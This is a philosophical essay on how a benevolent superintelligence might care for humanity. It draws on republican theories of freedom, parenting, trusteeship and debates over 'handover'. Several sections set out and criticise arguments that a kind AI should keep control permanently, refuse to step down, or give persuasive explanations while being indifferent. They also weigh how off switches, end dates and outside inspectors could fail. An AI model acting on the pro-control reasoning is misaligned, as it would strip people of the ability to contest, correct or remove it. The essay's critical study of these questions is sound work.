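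Keeping doctors' skills alive can harm patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine misdiagnoses one patient in 1,000 and human doctors misdiagnose one in 100. If the machine sees all of a city's 100,000 patients, it makes 100 mistakes. If doctors see 5,000 of them to stay in practice, the total rises to 145. The 45 additional patients who are misdiagnosed might reasonably object. The machine could prevent most of this harm by checking each diagnosis after the doctor makes it, but doctors who knew their work would be checked might get careless.

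Russell's warning is strongest if the machine may one day fail. A carer that never leaves gives people no such reason to manage without it, as the nurse example showed. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, has an argument that applies even to a carer that never leaves. He thinks Russell has misidentified the main loss, which would be our capacity to care rather than our knowledge, though the knowledge matters too. By caring, he means being drawn into things, people and projects so that they matter to us. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn", and fears that people may stop caring too.

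Rousse divides this capacity into four skills and thinks that a machine could weaken each by being helpful:

- **Receptivity** is being struck by something you weren't looking for. A dating app that presents a menu of suitable partners leaves less room for falling in love with an unsuitable one.
- **Articulation** is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words. Women who had put up with mistreatment at work could organize against it more easily once someone had coined the phrase "sexual harassment". Rousse thinks people lose this skill if a machine drafts their arguments for them.
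- **Commitment under uncertainty** is staking yourself on a person or project without a guarantee. A machine that always recommends the best option gives you less practice.
- **Coordination** is making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing things when they go wrong. If two people's assistants arrange everything between them, neither person has promised the other anything.

These skills need constant practice because as long as you care about something, as a daughter cares about her father, there is more to do for it.

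Rousse offers no measurements, and some of his examples are more convincing than others. A man whose assistant books his dentist appointments hasn't lost much, and he may spend the time he saves with his son. He loses more if the assistant writes his apology to his sister. The study of conversations with Claude found people who had sent messages like that and regretted it, which is at least consistent with what Rousse says about articulation.

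If Rousse is right, even a perfectly reliable carer has a reason to hold back. The nurse could change the man's dressing for as long as she stayed, but she couldn't love his children for him. Similarly, a machine can look after everything a person cares about, but it can't do the caring for him, so its help never makes his own skill at caring unnecessary. This gives care a goal that people can reach without coming close to the machine's abilities. Rousse admits that the capacity to care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their work too. He therefore adds that caring well requires accountability, respect for other people's autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination.

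In this second case, care would require the machine to bring people up to the thresholds they haven't reached. It would also often have to do less than it could, so that people keep enough of their own work, arguments and relationships to stay at those thresholds.

### The argument that a kind machine should keep control

Some people argue that care for humanity should not aim at its independence, at least in government. They think a benevolent AI should run the world and never hand back control, because humans would run it worse.

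The argument starts from the child in the sandpit, whom we expect to grow up because nearly every child does. We have no comparable reason to expect adults to become wise enough to run the world. People have urged one another to be wiser for as long as there have been written records, and this has had only modest success. Existing societies also don't treat adults as fully sovereign. They forbid many things and have procedures for taking decisions away from people they find incapable. If a machine could do what governments do with fewer mistakes, it might be able to leave each person more freedom than governments can. In that case, handing power back to human institutions would reduce people's freedom, health and safety. On this view, the machine should never tell us that we have grown up and are now free to destroy the world.

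That last point is hard to reject, because no sensible carer would step aside to let someone start a nuclear war. But a machine can keep people from destroying the world without running it, just as the adult can take away the glass without choosing what to build. The argument shows at most that a superintelligence should keep a few powers permanently, not that it should decide what children learn at school, how a town spends its money, or whether a country has a king.

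The argument also assumes that a worse result settles the matter, an assumption Darwall rejects for grown daughters and Resolution 1514 rejected for whole peoples. Someone who thinks only results count won't be persuaded by this, but he should still ask who measures the results. A machine that judged for itself that humans weren't ready for independence would be in the same position as a colonial power that made that judgment about its subjects.

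Another reply is that nobody has to choose between human rule and machine rule all at once. People could delegate air traffic control and keep criminal justice, then change their minds about either. This is attractive as long as they can take back what they delegate, but they may lose that ability if fewer of them understand air traffic control each year.

Some who want a superintelligence to raise humanity as a parent would accept that most adults today aren't fit to run the world. They hope it will keep us safe while we become wiser, then gradually withdraw. If we never become wiser, they say, it should never withdraw. This keeps independence as the goal but makes it conditional on our being judged wise enough, and the wrong judge could withhold it forever.

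Stepping back carries a risk for a superintelligence that it doesn't for the parents of one child, because humanity is many people with unequal power. If the superintelligence gave up control, the strongest country or company would probably take most of it, and everyone else might be no freer than before. A carer that wanted people to govern themselves would therefore have to care about how they shared the power it returned. Sparrow is pessimistic about a separate question, whether people could be free while the superintelligence kept even a few powers.

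### If neither is possible

In the last case, people can't match the machine and can't reach a good enough level without it, perhaps because the world has become too complicated or too dangerous. If Hinton is right that only AIs can protect us from rogue AIs, we are already heading for this case in safety, though we may manage well on our own in other areas, such as cooking and choosing friends.

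The best model here is the care that Sesha Kittay gets from people who don't expect her to become independent, rather than the care given to a baby or a pupil. A superintelligence could similarly find out what each person wants, let people decide whatever they can for themselves, and keep them company or make sure they have each other's company. Hinton's wish that the machine's care should not depend on our abilities matters most in this case.

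Sesha has an advantage over a superintelligence's dependents because other people can check on her parents. A brother, a doctor or an inspector understands roughly as much as her parents do. If nobody understands what a superintelligence is doing, nobody can easily tell whether it is caring for us. Philosophers of religion have argued about a very similar problem.

In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. We can see no good that its suffering serves, so Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and that a God of the traditional kind probably doesn't exist. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that we shouldn't expect to see such a good, even if there is one. He argued that a one-month-old baby can't understand why her parents let a doctor stick a needle in her, and that God's understanding exceeds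 ours by at least as much as her parents' exceeds hers. Wykstra later added that a more capable parent can plan further ahead, so the benefits of what God allows may be especially distant and hard for us to see.

Rowe thought the comparison with parents helped his side. When a loving mother has to let her child suffer for a reason he can't grasp, she stays beside him, comforts him, tells him she loves him and explains what she can. But many people who suffer terribly have no sense that anyone is with them. Trent Dougherty returned to the analogy in 2012 and concluded that Wykstra's side still needed further argument. One difficulty is that human parents often have excuses. A mother may have to go to work, and she can't make a baby understand vaccination. A more able parent has fewer such excuses.

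Wykstra's point is alarming when applied to a superintelligence. If a caring machine and an indifferent one would both do many things that look cruel or pointless to us, we can't tell from those acts which kind we have. People who wrongly trusted the machine would be unable to discover their mistake. Believers may have other grounds for trusting God, but nobody should trust a product in the same way just because it is clever.

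Rowe's point gives us reason to ask a superintelligence to explain its decisions, and a machine that can talk to eight billion people has very little excuse not to. If it closes a town's only bridge for a year, it can tell the residents that it found a crack, show them a photograph, and say what they should expect to see when the repair is finished. But an indifferent machine that wanted to be trusted could also give a kind and probably persuasive explanation. The townspeople would do better to send an engineer to inspect the crack, which they can do only while the town still has engineers.

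## Whether people can be free under a benevolent superior

Suppose a machine closes a town's bridge because of a crack, and the town's engineer finds the crack exactly where the machine said it was. Closing the bridge was sensible. But if she had found no crack, the town could only have asked the machine to reopen it. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think that having to ask is enough to make the townspeople unfree, however well the machine looks after them.

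### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living defender, often illustrates it with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's 1879 play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, except eat macaroons. But the law and customs of the time gave husbands wide power over their wives, so Torvald meets all three of Pettit's conditions for domination. He can interfere with Nora, for example by stopping her allowance. He can do so arbitrarily, since nothing forces him to consider her interests as she sees them. And he can interfere in choices she could otherwise make, such as what to eat or whom to visit.

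None of these conditions depends on what Torvald wants. If he came to love macaroons and never refused Nora anything again, he would still dominate her, because she could eat them only with his permission.

Some interference doesn't dominate anyone. A tax office takes people's money whether they like it or not, but if the law fixes the amount, they can appeal against a mistake and vote for a party that would change the law. Pettit thinks a decision stops being arbitrary when the people it affects can contest it "more or less effectively", so an appeals process that heard every complaint but never changed a bill would not be enough.

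Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow points out that this tests whether people feel dominated, which shows whether they are dominated only if their feelings are accurate. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) argues that under certain conditions, people who live in fear of rogue police officers or sexual harassers are unfree partly because of what they believe about the risk. The opposite mistake seems more likely with a superintelligence. People could enjoy its company so much that they felt entirely at ease and forgot it could overrule them.

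### Why a friendly machine would still be a master

Sparrow applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence that wishes people well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Someone dominates them if he could interfere in their choices at will, even if he never does.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, and they couldn't stop it.
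4. So people living with a superintelligence would be unfree, like the pets of a kind owner.
5. So anyone who cares about human freedom has a strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

Sparrow takes the third premise from the researchers he is criticizing, who worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to limit its power. The premise would be false if people could keep an off switch that the machine couldn't disable or talk them out of using.

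Sparrow agrees that a friendly machine could help by asking people what they want and then carrying it out, like a civil service that takes orders from parliament, but he thinks listening isn't enough. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Even if a superintelligence held regular referendums, it would still be free to ignore the results.

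The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that would never want to harm us. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but concludes that such a machine would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. Only a machine that couldn't act against our interests would leave us free, presumably because it was designed to be incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build one, and he wonders whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours.

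I think Sparrow's last worry is more important than his contrast between a machine that never wants to harm people and one that can't. Suppose a machine can't act against what it believes are Rosa's interests, and it decides that her choir is bad for her lungs. It could cancel the choir without breaking any rule in its design. For Rosa to be free, the machine would have to be designed to follow her own view of her interests, and she would need a way to correct it when it didn't.

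The claim about care recommends a guardian that plans to give up its power, a case Sparrow doesn't discuss. On Pettit's definition, the plan alone wouldn't make people any freer. They would still depend on the guardian to keep its word, since one that intends to leave in 2060 can change its mind in 2059. An end date that the guardian cannot move is different, because it limits what the guardian can do, not just what it intends to do. People would still be unfree until that date, but they might reasonably accept this for ten years even if they wouldn't accept it permanently.

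### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why Sparrow's argument matters by comparing AI research to boarding a plane. Most of us fly even though planes sometimes crash, because we expect to land safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, we would stay home without asking about the odds. Likewise, if the best possible result of AI research is a friendly superintelligence, and even that is bad, we don't need to know how likely it is.

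Luck reduces Sparrow's argument to three premises: we should want to be free; if so, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us; and if we shouldn't want that, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then applies the argument to God, assuming only a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the machine, and who might never intervene in the world. Nobody could overthrow such a God or meet him as an equal, and his goodness wouldn't make us free, since Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. So if Sparrow is right, we should also want there to be no God.

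The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many people shared his "cosmic authority problem". But Luck's argument should trouble anyone who likes the idea of a good God, even if they don't believe in one. They could answer it by showing a relevant difference between God and the machine, but Luck looks for one, finds none, and concludes that they should reject the first premise.

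Luck imagines two futures to show that we shouldn't want complete freedom. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that slowly corrupt them, and they decide to attack alien civilizations to protect their luxury. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops them. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something can still dominate us for the right reasons. He thinks the right reasons would be fairly serious. A machine should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

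Luck does show that freedom isn't worth keeping regardless of the consequences. But Sparrow can accept this, since he allows that people might sometimes be in circumstances where they should agree to be a machine's pets. Luck also makes the stronger claim that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be what made it bad, provided the machine was the right kind of agent. This doesn't follow from his example, because doing the right thing can still cause a real loss, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg.

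Luck's second future also needs a machine strong enough to stop humanity from going to war. Such a machine could just as easily close a school or depose a king. People might agree to let it keep only the power to prevent atrocities, but they could not enforce the agreement, so Sparrow would expect even a machine with only a few official powers to dominate us.

Unlike Luck's God, who is good by definition, a machine is good only if its engineers succeeded in making it good. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

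### Limiting a parent's power while the child is weak

Luck finds support for optimal freedom in ordinary family life, where he thinks parents should be able to dominate their children. He cites Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020), though she is much less comfortable with parents' power than he is.

A two-year-old can't contest decisions in the way Pettit requires, so Gheaus asks instead whether parents' power has to serve the child's interests. These interests include the child's well-being, being given the means to become autonomous, and being allowed to make the decisions she can already make. By this standard, parents dominate a child whenever they can set back her interests and get away with it.

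Gheaus doesn't think anyone could remove all of this power. A father makes many small decisions every day, and sometimes he will choose the museum he likes over the playground that would do his daughter more good. If an inspector checked each decision, father and daughter would lose the closeness she needs. So children are better off with parents who have some power to act against their interests, even though they gain nothing when parents use it. Gheaus calls this power justified but regrettable, whereas Luck concludes that we should object only to being "wrongly dominated".

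Gheaus would take away the powers that children don't need their parents to have. She objects most to parents' right to shut other people out. A mother can dismiss the nanny her son has loved for four years and stop him from ever seeing her again. Gheaus would let parents exclude others only for the child's own sake. She suggests that all children go to day care from an early age and have something like secular godparents, adults with a lasting relationship to the child that parents couldn't end. A boy who was miserable at home could then turn to one of them for a while. The state would have to check only that these adults were unlikely to harm children, which is easier than working out who would make the best parent.

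Another republican, John Ferejohn, would rely more on parents' virtue. Gheaus replies that virtue often fails, citing the figures on abuse and neglect, and that nobody would accept relying on it in governments, whose power we divide. None of her limits requires the child to become stronger first, so even a baby can have three adults who look out for her and can't get rid of each other.

In *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus notes that a kindly slave-owner can free his slaves, but a mother who handed her child over to the state would hardly be helping the child. A superintelligence would be in the slave-owner's position wherever people could manage without it, and could set them free. Where people still needed its care, it would be more like the mother, and someone would have to limit its power while it went on caring for them.

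### What could limit a superintelligence

A court can take a child away from violent parents because the police are stronger than the parents. All of Gheaus's limits depend on someone stronger who can enforce them, and nobody would be stronger than a superintelligence, except perhaps another one. This weakens every limit one might borrow from families or trusteeship.

Childhood ends at a set age, and parents can't postpone it. People could also set a date for a superintelligence to step down, but if it refused, they would have no court to appeal to. Its designers could try to make it unable to stay past that date, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this kind of built-in limit.

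Outside checks have a similar problem. United Nations inspectors could understand what they saw in a trust territory, and they reported to governments that didn't depend on the trustee. Human inspectors might not understand what a superintelligence was doing, and they would need to report to a body it didn't control. They could get help from other machines, but they would then have to trust those machines.

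Having several carers looks more promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three superintelligences has a one in ten chance of turning against people, and that any one good machine could restrain the others. If their faults were independent, the chance of all three turning against people would be one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they were copies of the same model, they would probably share the same faults, and the chance would stay close to one in ten. Three good machines could also agree about what was best for us, and they would then dominate us together, as two parents do when they both insist on a child's bedtime.

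The last limit is a right to leave. Nora walks out at the end of *A Doll's House*, and Torvald loses most of his hold over her. Someone who moved to an island with no machines would depend less on a superintelligence, but the superintelligence could still reach the island whenever it chose. Leaving would help much more if people could move from one superintelligence's care to another's, and if the second could keep the first away.

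People would find it easiest to set such limits before they needed them. For example, a city could let an AI system run its water supply for two years at a time, and keep enough staff to take back the pumps if the council didn't renew the arrangement. This works only while the staff can still run the pumps and the system can't stop them, so the city would need safeguards on the system as well as training for the staff.

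### Raising ability and lowering power

A carer can make a dependent more able, and it can also reduce its power over the dependent. These are easy to confuse in a family because they usually happen at about the same time. At eighteen, a young woman can cook, earn money and read a contract, and her parents lose their legal authority over her.

The life of Tiro, secretary to the Roman statesman Cicero, shows that becoming more capable and becoming free can happen separately. Tiro was a slave who took dictation, helped with Cicero's books and looked after some of his finances. Cicero was fond of him and depended on his work, but could still have sold him at any time, however skilled he became. Cicero lost most of his power over Tiro when he freed him in about 53 BC, although Tiro was no more capable than before.

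A carer can also lose power over someone who will never gain new abilities. If the law requires a judge's approval before doctors may sterilize a disabled girl, her parents can no longer arrange it alone. She may be safer from their mistakes even if she understands none of this.

A superintelligence could therefore teach people very well and still be their master. Suppose it spent fifty years teaching people medicine, engineering and law, until they could run every hospital and power station without it. They would be independent, but if it could still shut down any power station, it would dominate them as much as before. It might dominate them more if its abilities had grown faster than theirs. So a carer that aims only at people's independence can fully succeed and still leave them unfree.

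A superintelligence would find it harder to give up power over people than Cicero did when he freed Tiro. Roman law upheld Tiro's freedom, and Cicero couldn't simply take it back. A superintelligence could destroy its weapons and hand people control of the power stations, but if it was clever enough to regain both, it would have lost very little power. To lose more, it would have to accept a restraint it couldn't undo or become less capable. Either might expose people to a danger it had been holding off, so a superintelligence that cared about them might hesitate for honest reasons, though it could also use those reasons as an excuse.

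Ability still matters, because people need some of it to use whatever checks they have. The town's engineer has to know what a crack looks like, but the town also has to be able to reopen the bridge if she doesn't find one.

### Handover

This became a public argument in late 2026. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big companies. He told her he could see no future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. It wasn't what he preferred, but he feared extinction more. Teslo found that many people there counted such a "handover" among the better outcomes.

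Ruxandra Teslo cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what they would want it to want. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was aligned. She also can't see what democracy would mean after the handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she adds that a permanent handover could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

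On Pettit's account, even unanimous consent would not be enough to make people free. Nora agreed to marry Torvald, and he dominated her anyway. Freedom depends on whether people can still contest the arrangement after agreeing to it. Voters could delegate something for two years and keep that ability, but a vote to hand over power permanently would take it away from them and from children not yet born.

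Some supporters of a handover want the machine to depart far from what people now believe. The research group Forethought published an argument that, if we hand over to AIs at all, they should be ones that philosophize carefully and act on their conclusions, even if these differ greatly from current practice. The author worries that machines might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. The worry is serious because people in earlier centuries were confident about slavery. But a machine like this would be close to Luck's right kind of agent and very far from Pettit's idea of a power that people control. As it got better at ethics, its reasons might make less sense to the people it governed.

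It is unclear how many people want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, quotes an estimate by Teslo, a newcomer, that 30 to 40 percent of people working on AI safety support one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company supported one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover would be unwelcome but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build a superintelligence. Sparrow reached much the same conclusion, but he considered people's loss of freedom reason enough.

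### Power that nobody can understand

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the bioethicist Nick Agar made a related argument about people who might use technology to make themselves far more capable than the rest of us. He thought our values depend on the kind of creature we are, so we have no reason to want to become something else. He also feared that such beings would threaten everyone else's autonomy even if they meant well, because everyone else would still be ruled by a power they couldn't comprehend.

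The sociologist James Hughes was one of the four writers Agar argued against. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's argument about enhanced humans but now accepts it about machines. He expects people to change gradually and one at a time, through medical treatments that democracies can regulate. A woman with an implant for her dementia still votes, pays taxes and grieves, and she is still someone's daughter. He thinks a superintelligence would arrive all at once, and even its makers wouldn't understand it.

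Pettit's account helps explain why it matters whether people can understand the power above them. To contest a decision, they have to be able to say what is wrong with it. The engineer can check the machine's decision if it closes the bridge because of a crack, but not if it relies on a calculation about the next two hundred years that no human could follow. An official right to contest such decisions would be of little use to her, even if the machine were willing to listen to her objections.

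Hughes is less convincing about enhanced humans. The first thousand people to double their intelligence might well dominate everyone else, even if they did it gradually and loved their families. He partly answers this when he complains that billionaires already have superhuman powers and see their interests as separate from ours. But other people can usually understand a billionaire's reasons, and a parliament he doesn't control can still tax him.

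Hughes proposes something like a strict immigration policy for machines. Democratic states would decide whether machines with wills of their own should exist, examine their values and behaviour, and extend their legal rights as they earned trust. He would admit beings that are prepared to live with us "in rough equality" and under moral codes that both sides can understand. A superintelligence might learn to explain its moral code, but it could hardly be our equal in power. Thirty years of perfect behaviour would give people better evidence that it meant well, but Agar's argument already allows for good intentions.
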